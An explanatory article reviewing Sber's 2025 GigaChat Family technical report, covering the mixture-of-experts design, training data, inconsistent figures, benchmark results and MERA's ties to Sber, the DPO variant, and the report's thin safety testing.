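# The GigaChat Family Technical Report (2025): Training, Alignment and Safety Disclosures

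## What is the GigaChat report, and which models does it describe?

GigaChat is a chat assistant from Sber, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. The name also covers the large language models behind the assistant, which write by predicting text piece by piece. In September 2020 the bank shortened its brand from Sberbank to Sber and launched smart speakers, a TV box and a group of virtual assistants, as Cordell (2020) reported in The Moscow Times. It released GigaChat in April 2023 as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT, at first by invitation only, according to Reuters' *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat* (2023). Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, has since told Reuters that Russia is marketing "sovereign AI" to countries uneasy about Western models. He conceded that this AI would at first be slower and less clever than its foreign competitors.

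The developers work at SaluteDevices, a Sber company in Moscow. Their platform for labelling training data uses a SberDevices web address. SberDevices is the part of the Sber group that makes speech technology, AI products and smart devices, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Sberbank* page.

*GigaChat Family* (2025) is a 14-page technical report by the GigaChat team. It came out as a preprint on 11 June 2025 and again that summer in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting ran from 27 July to 1 August. The byline is only "GigaChat team", but a section before the references lists the 33 members and their tasks, and the conference's online entry lists 33 people as authors. The report appeared in the system demonstrations track, which is for working software that other researchers can try, so part of it describes the product.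 Anyone can chat with GigaChat Max on a web page by typing or speaking, and registered users can also upload files. A Telegram bot does much the same and can also use Kandinsky, an image generator. The rest of the report covers model design, training, data and test results.

### Six models, three of them open

Three of the models in the report, GigaChat-A3B-base, GigaChat-A3B-instruct and GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5, are open. Anyone may download their weights, the numbers set during training, and the MIT licence lets users run, alter and sell the models. The other three, GigaChat 2, GigaChat 2 Pro and GigaChat 2 MAX, are closed, and users can reach them only through Sber's own services. The open models are an early version of the family, and Sber used to offer them through its programming interface as well.

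Nearly all the technical detail concerns the open models. For the closed models, the report gives scores but does not describe their size, architecture or training data. The closed models have the best scores. On MERA, a set of Russian-language tests with a public leaderboard, the closed GigaChat 2 MAX scores 0.670 overall, compared with 0.512 for the open GigaChat-A3B-instruct.

The open weights were public well before the report. MERA's entry for GigaChat-20B-A3B, the model's full release name, was created on 13 December 2024 and already linked to the weights. The file dates match in *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* by ai-sage, the team's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Version 1.5 was online by February 2025. In ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-v1.5 bf16*, the team credits "improved alignment" for higher scores on two "arena" tests, which compare a model's answers with another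 model's. The score rose from 20.8 to 29.6 on the Russian edition of Arena Hard and from 41.1 to 49.1 on Arena General. (The team lists the second gain as 9 points, but the figures differ by 8.) Other measures did not change.

Sber presented the closed GigaChat 2 models for business customers on 13 March 2025, according to IANS's *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*. The June report therefore described open models that were half a year old and closed models that were three months old. Sber has since gone through generations 3 to 4.

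### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more likely. GigaChat-A3B-base is the product of this stage, so it can continue a text but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

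The team's usage examples show the difference between the base model and version 1.5. The example in ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-base* gives the model a Russian opening line saying that a detailed proof of the fixed-point theorem follows, which the model then continues. The example for ai-sage's version 1.5 asks for the proof directly.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example dialogues, turned the base model into GigaChat-A3B-instruct. For version 1.5, the team added direct preference optimization (DPO), using its own modified formula. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

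### How the open models work

All three open models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Most language models are stacks of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. In a "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. An MoE layer replaces the one large feed-forward network with many small ones, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. Any specialization among the experts develops during training rather than being assigned in advance.

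The GigaChat team took its version of the idea from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, describe how such a layer handles a token. The token arrives as a list of numbers, u. A router compares u with a reference vector for each expert and turns the results into scores that add up to one. It keeps the highest few scores and sets the rest to zero, so that the corresponding experts do no work. A couple of shared experts skip the contest and run on every token. The layer then adds everything together:

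$$h = u + \sum_{\text{shared}} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u) + \sum_{\text{routed}} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

Here FFN<sub>i</sub>(u) is the output of expert i, g<sub>i</sub> is its score (or zero), and h is the output passed to the next layer. The shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that all texts need, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a small test model and kept the amount of computation the same, the prediction error rose sharply, from 1.808 to 2.414.

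The GigaChat team reports that the open models have 20 billion parameters in total, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any one token. They have 28 layers, each except the first with 64 routed and 2 shared experts, and a context of 131,000 tokens, the most text the model can take into account at once. The report's architecture table omits how many of the 64 routed experts each token uses, and the 3.3 billion figure can't be checked without that number. The released configuration file sets it at 6, according to the copy included with *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-mlx-4bit*, a compressed conversion of the model by an outside user, madgnu. That allows about 75 million different selections of routed experts in each layer that has them.

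The layout is very close to that of DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model.

| | GigaChat-A3B | DeepSeekMoE 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Layers | 28 | 28 |
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 64 |
| Routed experts used per token | 6 | 6 |
| Shared experts per layer | 2 | 2 |
| Attention heads | 16 | 16 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 16 |
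| Vocabulary (distinct tokens) | 128,256 | about 100,000 |

A model must keep the output of its key-value heads in memory as a text grows, so halving the number of these heads helps with long contexts.

Other sizes in madgnu's copy clarify two puzzling remarks in the report. The team writes that it expanded the "intermediate dimension", the inner width of the feed-forward part, to 14,336, as in the dense model Mistral 7B. Each expert is only 1,792 wide, but eight run at once (six routed, two shared), and 8 × 1,792 = 14,336. The team also writes that experts are "shared across layers" to save parameters, which cannot be literally true. If each of the 27 MoE layers has its own 66 experts, the sizes in the file add up to about 20.6 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active. That total matches the figure in ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct GGUF*, whereas a single set of experts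 for all the layers would give less than 2 billion. The phrase is probably a slip for the shared experts that run on every token.

The first layer is an ordinary feed-forward layer because routers are hard to train. A router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. The usual remedy is a small penalty for uneven use. The GigaChat team also tracked how evenly tokens were spread over the experts and how confident the router's choices were, and found that some experts received hardly any tokens. The team removed the router from the first layer based on plots of expert use. Dai and colleagues had already done the same after seeing that expert use was slowest to balance in that layer.

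### Faster than what?

The MoE design is meant to make the models faster. The team reports that, in its experiments on the same data, the design doubled training speed and cut the delay in producing answers by 40% compared with "similarly sized" dense models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B. The gains came partly from GPU code that computes only the blocks of numbers belonging to the chosen experts, so the team didn't have to spread the experts over different machines.

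"Similarly sized" is a loose description, since Llama 3 8B has well under half of GigaChat's total parameters and more than twice its active ones. In the speed table in ai-sage's base-model card, GigaChat produces 137 tokens a second and Llama 3 8B produces 83. That is 39% less time per token, which is very likely the source of the 40% figure. Qwen2.5-3B, a dense model with 3 billion parameters, produces 135 tokens a second, so GigaChat's speed and its gain over Llama are about what its active parameters would suggest. Two other MoE models in the table, one of them DeepSeek's, are slightly faster and slightly smaller. No similar table supports the claim of doubled training speed, but it is plausible. Dai and colleagues found that their 16-billion-parameter model needed only about 40% of the computation of a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, with comparable results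 overall and somewhat worse ones on multiple-choice exams.

An MoE model gains speed but needs more memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and the computer has to hold all of them. At two bytes per parameter, the file in ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-GGUF* takes up 41.2 gigabytes, and a version that stores the weights at lower precision still needs 11.7.

### What "from scratch" covers

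The GigaChat team says it created the family "from scratch" for Russian, doing its own pre-training. The makers of models such as RuadaptQwen2.5 instead took the weights of the Chinese model Qwen and trained them further on Russian text.

The claim covers the weights but not the code that runs them. The release by ai-sage carries the tag "deepseek" and includes files named configuration_deepseek.py and modelling_deepseek.py. The configuration file gives the model's class as DeepseekForCausalLM. DeepSeek had published files with almost the same names alongside its own 16-billion-parameter model. The file sizes differ, so the GigaChat team evidently adapted the code. Some training settings also match, including the weight of the penalty for uneven expert use (0.001) and the spread of the random starting weights (0.006).

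None of this contradicts the claim, because the code specifies which calculations the model performs, while training sets the weights. Reusing published model code is common, and it is convenient for users because existing software can already run the model. The two models differ in vocabulary, key-value heads and total size, so Sber cannot simply have renamed DeepSeek's weights. However, outsiders have only the team's word that the weights started out random.

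In the report's conclusion, the team calls GigaChat "the only model developed from scratch" in pre-training specifically for Russian. This is harder to accept, because the report's own survey of earlier work mentions a collection of 13 Russian language models by Zmitrovich and colleagues, including ruGPT-3. The introduction's narrower claim, that GigaChat is the first such family with an MoE design, is easier to defend.

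### Steering by expert

An appendix to the report describes an experiment on whether the experts of GigaChat-A3B-base specialise by subject. The team fed the model texts from the Pile, a large and mostly English public collection. For each text, it counted how often the model used each routed expert in each layer and divided by the number of tokens. The model has 27 MoE layers with 64 routed experts each, so this gave a list of 1,728 numbers per text. The team then used two standard programs, UMAP to compress the lists so that similar ones lie close together and HDBSCAN to find dense groups. Texts on the same subject grouped together, with recognisable clusters for sport, cooking, biology and programming.

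This shows that the router's choices correlate with the subject. It is weaker evidence that some experts specialize in cooking, because a router that responded to single words would produce much the same clusters.

The team then tried to use the fingerprints to steer what the model wrote about. They averaged the fingerprints within each cluster, set every value below 3/e to zero, where e is the number of routed experts per layer, and pushed the router towards the remaining experts during generation. With the sport profile, the model wrote about sport, and the team saw similar effects for other subjects. The team calls this the "mechanism of concentration" in its code repository, *GigaChat*.

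The threshold of 3/64 does not quite match its description. The team says it keeps experts used at least three times as often as expected, which would be correct if each token went to one expert per layer. Each token goes to six, so even use would give each expert 6/64, or about 0.094, uses per token, and the threshold is half of that. Either the team also divided by six and left this out of the text, or the filter let through far more experts than intended.

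The team warns that the method may harm the model's language ability and promises a fuller analysis. For the experiment, the report gives no measurements of how often the steering worked or how much it degraded the writing.

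## What does it disclose about training and capability tests, and do the figures agree?

GigaChat-A3B-base, the open model underlying both chat versions, was trained on web pages, books and papers, program code, and synthetic text from language models. For each source, *GigaChat Family* gives the number of unique tokens collected and the number used in training, counting repeats. Dividing the second by the first gives the average number of times each token was used.

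| Source | Unique tokens | Tokens read in training | Average readings | Share of all tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.4 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 1.3 | 68% |
| Books and papers | 630 billion | 1.3 trillion | 2.1 | 16% |
| Code | 230 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.7 | 16% |
| Synthetic text | 9 billion | 81 billion | 9.0 | 1% |

The team repeated the smaller sources most. Code makes up 4% of the unique text but 16% of the training text, counting repeats, and the team used the synthetic text nine times.

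The web pages come from 2017 to 2023 copies of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A small classifier picked pages in six languages, and then language models and other filters selected the educational and informative ones. The team scanned open-access books and academic articles, and took much of the code from the public StarCoder2 collection. The synthetic part consists of mathematics and Python exercises. For the mathematics, a model solved each problem several times, and the team decided what to keep based on how much the answers agreed.

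The team removed exact duplicates from all the data but near-duplicates only from the English part. So the Russian part probably contains many lightly altered copies of the same pages, which would make its count of "unique" tokens somewhat too high.

### How Russian is the training data?

English makes up 63.76% of the web data, Russian 26.49%, Portuguese 7.80% and Arabic 1.90%. Kazakh and Uzbek together make up less than 0.06%, or at most 2.6 billion tokens, although the team names both among the languages it wants to support.

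The report gives no language shares for the books and papers, so the Russian share of the training data can only be estimated as a range. If the team repeated web pages equally in all languages, Russian web text made up about 18% of the training data. If every book and paper were also in Russian, the total Russian share would be 34%.

This is a lot of Russian, with over a trillion unique tokens from the web alone, but describing the family as pre-trained "specifically for the Russian language" suggests a larger share. The team also criticises two Russian competitors, MTS AI's Cotype and Yandex's YandexGPT, because they are "not fully pre-trained on Russian texts", which is also true of GigaChat. Mixing in other data is sensible for a model that must also write code and answer in English, and the description would be fair if it meant only that the team gave Russian unusual weight.

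The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is more clearly Russian. The team built it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Frequent words become one token and rare words several, so a tokenizer built mainly on English splits Russian words into small pieces. The team made more than a hundred candidates, varying the proportions of Russian, English, other languages and code in the sample, and compared them by average characters per token. The ACL proceedings version of *GigaChat Family* labels the natural-language samples as wiki text.

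| Tokenizer | Characters per token, Russian | Characters per token, English | Tokens for a Russian article of 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat, variant 1 | 4.18 | 4.47 | 2,392 |
| GPT-4o | 3.40 | 4.68 | 2,941 |
| Llama 3 | 3.02 | 4.62 | 3,311 |
| Qwen2 | 2.70 | 4.50 | 3,704 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 4.62 | 4,902 |

GigaChat uses 19% fewer tokens than GPT-4o for the Russian article and about 5% more for an English one of the same length. Fewer tokens mean less computation and room for more text in the context window. The open model generates 1.65 times as many tokens per second as Llama 3 8B, but about 2.3 times as many characters per second in Russian, because each token covers more text on average.

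The report lists five GigaChat tokenizer variants without saying which one the team released. It was probably variant 1, which has the best average over all the samples. The difference matters little for Russian, where the variants range from 4.00 to 4.20. Anyone can identify the released variant by testing the tokenizer file that ai-sage published with the weights.

### The step count and the token totals

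The report's description of the main training run contains an impossible figure. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 16.8 million tokens, and the run "accumulated 9.5 trillion tokens across 8k pre-training steps". With one batch per step, 8,000 steps give

$$2048 \times 8192 \times 8000 \approx 0.13 \text{ trillion tokens},$$

about a seventieth of the stated total. Reaching 9.5 trillion takes

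$$\frac{9.5 \times 10^{12}}{2048 \times 8192} \approx 566{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

The learning-rate schedule also suggests the longer run. The team gradually raised the learning rate, which sets how far each batch can move the weights, over the first 2,000 batches and first cut it 30% of the way through training. In a run of 8,000 steps, the warm-up would take up a quarter of it and the first cut would come only 400 steps later. The "8k" is most likely the context length, given by mistake, since the next paragraph calls this stage the "initial 8K context". The conference version gives the same figure.

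The token totals disagree too, though less badly. The data table adds up to 8.3 trillion, the main text gives 9.5 trillion for the first stage, and an appendix gives about 10 trillion for the complete process. The first stage was followed by training on a further 1.8 trillion tokens of longer texts. If the data table covers only the first stage, adding the 1.8 trillion gives 10.1 trillion, which fits the appendix. The main text's figure does not fit, because adding 1.8 trillion to it gives 11.3 trillion.

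Training on longer texts raised the context from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to about 128,000. GigaChat encodes a token's position by rotating parts of the list of numbers that represents the token, and the team slowed the rotation at each stage so that the model could still tell distant positions apart. The team says a few thousand steps would have been enough, but it used tens of thousands, so most of the 1.8 trillion tokens were unnecessary for this purpose. It tested the result with PassKey, in which a model must find a number hidden in a long text, and with LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. The report gives no scores from either, and neither tests Russian. The team's own description in MERA's *GigaChat-20B-A3B* (2024) lists a context of only 32,000 tokens, while the report lists 131,000.

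### Computation and emissions

The report does not state how much computation the training took. A common rule of thumb allows an estimate: about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the corrections. With 3.3 billion active parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens,

$$6 \times (3.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (9.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}.$$

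The result would be 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> with 8.3 trillion tokens and 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> with 11.3 trillion, so the disagreement over token totals hardly changes the scale. The rule leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and some of the work on long contexts.

The report puts carbon dioxide emissions at 251 tonnes for the base model, 253 for GigaChat-A3B-instruct and 255 for version 1.5. By its own estimate of 1.6 tonnes per passenger for a return flight between New York and London, 251 tonnes equals about 157 such trips. The team calculated emissions by multiplying the electricity used by the data centre's overhead and by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour, but the report gives none of these three inputs. The 251 tonnes could correspond to half a gigawatt-hour of electricity on a grid that emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, or five times as much on one that emits 100. The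 report also omits the type of chip and the hours of use. Its only hint about hardware is a remark on communication delays in clusters of more than 256 GPUs.

### What the team withholds

The GigaChat Family Technical Report states in its limitations section that the results "cannot be independently replicated or verified", because the datasets for the proprietary models are closed. The report also provides no download of the open models' training data. It names public collections such as Common Crawl and StarCoder2, but it does not list the books or describe the filters in enough detail for anyone to rebuild the selection.

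The team also withholds the number of tokens, training stages, computation and emissions for the closed GigaChat 2 models. The MERA leaderboard's submission form has fields for a training description and the pre-training data, but both contain only a dash in MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025).

The report criticizes Cotype and YandexGPT for a lack of transparency about training methods and architecture. The GigaChat team was more open about its small models than the developers of those systems were, but the same criticism applies to its best models, which produced the report's best scores.

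### Strong on Russian facts, weak at code

The report compares the open chat models with three others of roughly similar size on eleven tests. Scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows most of these tests, with the closed GigaChat 2 MAX in the last column.

| Test | GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GigaChat 2 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 0.378 | 0.854 | 0.683 | 0.871 |
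| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.433 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.899 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 0.774 | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.956 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.393 | 0.704 | 0.329 | 0.773 |
| MMLU in English (exam questions) | 0.650 | 0.710 | 0.682 | 0.860 |
| MMLU in Russian | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.805 |
| RUBQ (factual questions in Russian) | 0.688 | 0.373 | 0.484 | 0.723 |
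| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.762 | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.832 |

Version 1.5 clearly outscores the two small models it is compared with on RUBQ and Winogrande, and scores close to them on exam questions. It is far behind them on code and on following instructions. The introduction describes the open GigaChat models as "comparable" to the best open models of similar size, which is true of only some of these tests.

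The team attributes the gaps in mathematics and programming to the model's few active parameters, but its own earlier figures suggest another cause for the programming gap. In the table in the team's repository *GigaChat*, the base model solves 32.3% of HumanEval, ahead of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B at 25.6%. Fine-tuning barely changed GigaChat's score, which rose to 32.9%, while the Llama score in the report is 68.3%. Only 4% of GigaChat's fine-tuning examples were code, which looks like a better explanation than size, at least for the gap with Llama.

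Version 1.5 also scored lower on MATH in the report, at 0.393 compared with 0.462 for the earlier version, although ai-sage had announced no change outside the chat arenas. Its HumanEval score rose from 0.329 to 0.378, a difference of only eight problems out of 164.

GigaChat 2 MAX beats the small models on every test except a cybersecurity quiz, where the Russian model T-Lite scores 0.883 and MAX scores 0.832. Beating small models is a low standard for a company's flagship. The report relies on MERA for a comparison with the leading models of the time.

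### MERA and its ties to the GigaChat team

*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 21 tasks, including logic problems, general-knowledge quizzes and the Russian school-leaving exam. Developers run their models with fixed prompts and upload the answers to a website that scores them automatically. Experts check the logs before a result goes on the public leaderboard. The total is a plain average of the main task scores, and the 15 main scores in MERA's entry for GigaChat 2 MAX average 0.670, which matches its reported total.

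On the report's MERA table, GigaChat 2 MAX is fourth of the five leading models it groups together.

| | MERA total |
|---|---|
| People | 0.852 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | 0.512 |

The human score comes mostly from paid native speakers, whose answers the organisers combined by majority vote. It reflects how well careful non-specialists perform, and several models beat it on the exam questions.

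Two tasks account for 0.024 of GigaChat 2 MAX's 0.028 lead over GPT-4o: the school-leaving exam and ruModAr, which asks for arithmetic with altered rules. GigaChat 2 MAX has the best score of any model in the table on both, with 0.581 on the exam and 0.963 on ruModAr. Even the small GigaChat-A3B-instruct scores 0.853 on ruModAr, compared with 0.729 for GPT-4o and 0.608 for its own base model. Fine-tuning on similar exercises would produce this pattern, but so would practice in giving a bare number, since ruModAr accepts only exact matches. The report describes no search for test questions in the training data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

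That gap matters more because the benchmark and the models come largely from the same company. Sixteen of the MERA paper's 20 authors list SaluteDevices, GigaChat's developer, as an employer. Alena Fenogenova, the first author, worked on evaluation for the GigaChat report and coordinated its research. The GigaChat group that prepares fine-tuning data includes Nikita Savushkin, another MERA author, and Daria Latortseva, whom Fenogenova and colleagues thank for her work on one of the exam sets. Artem Chervyakov, MERA's second author, is also on the online author list for *GigaChat Family*.

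MERA's rules forbid training on benchmark data, and it keeps the answers to its main tasks private to keep them out of training data collected from the web. (The answers to its ethics tasks, which don't count towards the total score, are public.) But the organisers and supporting experts can see the private answers, so for a Sber model this protection depends on a separation between colleagues that neither paper describes. MERA's *Find a benchmark* page calls the project independent. The AI Alliance, an industry association, runs it, and its partners include MTS AI, which makes a competing model. There is no sign that anyone misused the answers, and a rigged benchmark would presumably have put GigaChat 2 MAX higher than seventh, its place on the leaderboard in 2025. Still, "independent" is too strong a word, because Sber's own staff largely wrote the test.

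Later models have overtaken all these scores. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took first place with 0.862, above the human score, according to MERA's *Claude-Opus-4.6* (2026). It could write up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, and the settings listed for GigaChat 2 MAX don't include this option. Two weeks earlier, Sber's GigaChat 3.1 Ultra had scored 0.712, for 22nd place, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). The smaller GigaChat 2 Pro kept its score of 0.649 but fell from 9th place in MERA's *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025) to 38th a year later.

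Some of MERA's tasks were also poor measures of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 led the overall ranking but solved only 23% of the benchmark's Russian version of HumanEval on the first attempt, compared with 50% for GigaChat 2 MAX. Its low score probably reflects the required answer format more than programming skill, which makes the open GigaChat's 3.7% on the same task hard to interpret. In September 2026, the AI Alliance launched a new text leaderboard with 12 private tests because the best models had reached or passed the human level on several of the old ones (MERA, 2026).

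## How were the models aligned, and what does the report say about safety?

Researchers use "alignment" for anything from making a chatbot agreeable to keeping a powerful AI system under human control. *GigaChat Family* mostly uses it in the first sense. The team aligned its open models with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO for version 1.5 only.

GigaChat-A3B-instruct was trained on about 250,000 items. Professional annotators judged the dialogues on instruction-following, consistency with the context, factual accuracy and safety. They also picked the best of several answers from different versions of the model. To help the model recall facts from rare documents, the team generated further examples from the pre-training texts. The team has not published the annotators' guidelines, so it is unclear whether "safety" covered only dangerous content, such as bomb-making instructions, or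 also political jokes.

The published mix has nine categories. General knowledge from the web makes up 34%, science and calls to outside software 16% each, text editing 12%, ordinary chats 10%, long books and code 4% each, business 3% and translation 1%. These add up to 100%, and none is for safety. The chats may well include examples of refusing dangerous requests, but outsiders can't tell how many.

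The team ran the fine-tuning several times and saved the model twice in each pass through the data. It then chose the best version using "a variety of heuristics" and results on the benchmarks in the report, which mainly cover knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions. Choosing a model by the same benchmarks used to report its performance slightly inflates the scores.

### How DPO works, and what the team changed

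DPO starts from a request x with a preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>l</sub> (for "winner" and "loser"). The training program compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model, and works out how much more likely each answer has become:

$$r_w = \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}, \qquad r_l = \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer to request x, and p<sub>0</sub> is the same probability for the reference model. A value of zero means no change, and a negative value means that the answer has become less likely. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. In ordinary DPO the loss for one pair is

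$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, often about 0.1, controls how far the model drifts from the reference.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose training makes the preferred answer half as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. The gap widens, so the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which no annotator may have seen. The GigaChat team attributes hallucinations (invented facts) and instability to this focus on the gap.

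The team also complains that DPO ignores openings that the two answers share. If both begin with the same words, those words add the same amount to r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>l</sub> and cancel out, so the loss gives the model no reason to keep a good opening. The modified loss is meant to cure both problems:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta_w r_w - \beta_l r_l\big) + r_w$$

The loss has separate weights for the preferred answer (β<sub>w</sub>) and the rejected one (β<sub>l</sub>). When β<sub>w</sub> is larger than β<sub>l</sub>, the terms for an opening shared by both answers no longer cancel, and training makes that opening more likely. The report does not give the values, but the team says it wanted to favour improving good answers over suppressing bad ones, which implies a larger β<sub>w</sub>.

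The last term has the wrong sign for its stated purpose. The team describes it as a "negative log-likelihood term", which would reward the model for making the preferred answer more likely. That would be −r<sub>w</sub>, and the formula has +r<sub>w</sub>. The effect shows in how the loss changes with r<sub>w</sub>:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial r_w} = 1 - \beta_w\,\sigma(\beta_l r_l - \beta_w r_w)$$

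Since σ is always below 1, this slope is positive for any β<sub>w</sub> below 1. The loss therefore rises as the preferred answer becomes more likely, so minimising it makes that answer less likely. The table shows the calculation for β<sub>w</sub> = 0.2, with the rejected answer left unchanged.

| Probability of the preferred answer | First term | Loss as printed (+r<sub>w</sub>) | Loss with a minus sign (−r<sub>w</sub>) |
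|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.765 | 0.072 | 1.458 |
| Unchanged | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Doubled | 0.626 | 1.319 | −0.067 |

As printed, the formula gives a model a better score as the probability of the preferred answer falls towards zero. Version 1.5 writes usable answers and did better than its predecessor in the arena tests, so the plus sign is very probably a misprint and the team trained with a minus sign. With a minus sign, the term amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, because the reference probability is fixed. The proceedings version of *GigaChat Family* has the same plus sign, and the team has not published the training code, which would settle the question.

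The report doesn't say how many preference pairs the team used, who chose between the answers, or whether any pair concerned a harmful request. Its limitations section says the models "have been specifically aligned to generate long and aesthetically pleasing chat responses", which some users may find wordy. The "improved alignment" that ai-sage announced for version 1.5 referred to higher scores in the two arena tests. Judges in such tests tend to favour long, well-formatted answers, so part of the gain may come from style.

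### 178 choices between two answers

The report's only test of values is ruHHH, a part of MERA named after the words "helpful, honest and harmless". The questions come from a set that researchers at Anthropic published in 2021. According to MERA's *ruHHH*, a model translated them into Russian, and people then checked and corrected the translations. Each item contains a user's request and two replies, and the model being tested has to give the number of the better reply. There are 61 items on honesty, 59 on helpfulness and 58 on harmlessness.

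The report gives the results as fractions to three decimal places. Converted into correct answers, they look less precise.

| | Honest (of 61) | Helpful (of 59) | Harmless (of 58) | Total (of 178) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 51 | 52 | 56 | 159 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 51 | 54 | 155 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 49 | 49 | 55 | 153 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 47 | 54 | 152 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 43 | 50 | 145 |
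| People | 43 | 47 | 55 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49 | 45 | 46 | 140 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 | 42 | 49 | 46 | 137 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | 42 | 46 | 44 | 132 |
| GigaChat-A3B-base | 35 | 35 | 32 | 102 |

The team says its closed models have "the best or nearly the best" scores for harmlessness. GigaChat 2 MAX matches the human score, but it answered only one more question correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, has the best score in the table, although its overall MERA score is lower than that of the small open GigaChat. The base model gave 32 correct answers on harmlessness, close to the 29 expected from random guessing, so fine-tuning did teach the model something about which replies people prefer.

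The team also suggests that DPO may help a model recognise helpful answers, citing a 7% gain for version 1.5. That gain is three more correct answers, 49 instead of 46, which chance alone could easily produce. The team's December 2024 MERA entry for the open chat model, evidently the same model, had 47 correct answers on helpfulness and 41 on harmlessness, compared with 46 and 44 in the report. Its harmlessness score therefore differed by three questions without any DPO.

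The main weakness of ruHHH as a safety test is that the model only chooses between two replies and never writes its own, which a larger set of questions would not fix. A model may reliably choose a refusal over bomb-making instructions when given both, but still write the instructions when given only the request, as it would be in real use. The test questions and answers are also public, so they may have been in the training data of any of these models.

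MERA has another ethics test, ruEthics, which the team ran but left out of the report. According to MERA's *ruEthics*, the test has 645 items, each about a situation with two characters, which people labelled by five standards: virtue, law, morality, justice and utilitarianism. The score is the correlation between the model's verdicts and those labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. GigaChat 2 MAX scores between 0.311 and 0.457, depending on the standard and on whether the question asks what is "correct", "good" or "ethical". The open chat model scores between 0.249 and 0.403, according to MERA. These correlations are moderate, and they too measure how the models judge behaviour, not how the models themselves behave.

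The report has no figures on how often the models refuse harmful requests or mistakenly refuse harmless ones. It describes no testing by outsiders and no red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The team also reports no test of whether the models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. The closest test is CyberMetric, the computer security quiz among the capability tests. The team presents it as a test of knowledge, where higher scores are better, and does not discuss how an attacker might use that knowledge.

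### An ethical statement and an unexplained filter

The ethical statement after the conclusion lists four kinds of misuse to which the research "should not contribute":

- legislative applications or censorship
- disinformation, or infringing the right to access information
- dehumanising or misrepresenting people or their religions, cultures or beliefs
- promoting harmful or discriminatory content

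The safeguard is a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content, built into the models' programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests to Sber's servers. This seems to conflict with the first item on the list, though the team may have meant "content filter". The report doesn't explain what the filter blocks, whether it checks users' requests or the models' answers, or how often it makes mistakes.

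People who download the open models do not get the filter, which is part of the service rather than the weights. The list of misuses does not bind them either, because the MIT licence contains no such conditions. According to a footnote in the report, users may fine-tune and re-host the models "without restrictions". A user could therefore legally fine-tune a model to remove whatever caution the annotators had taught it. Many developers release models on similar terms, but the only safeguard in these three models is the team's own fine-tuning, and the team did not test how well it works.

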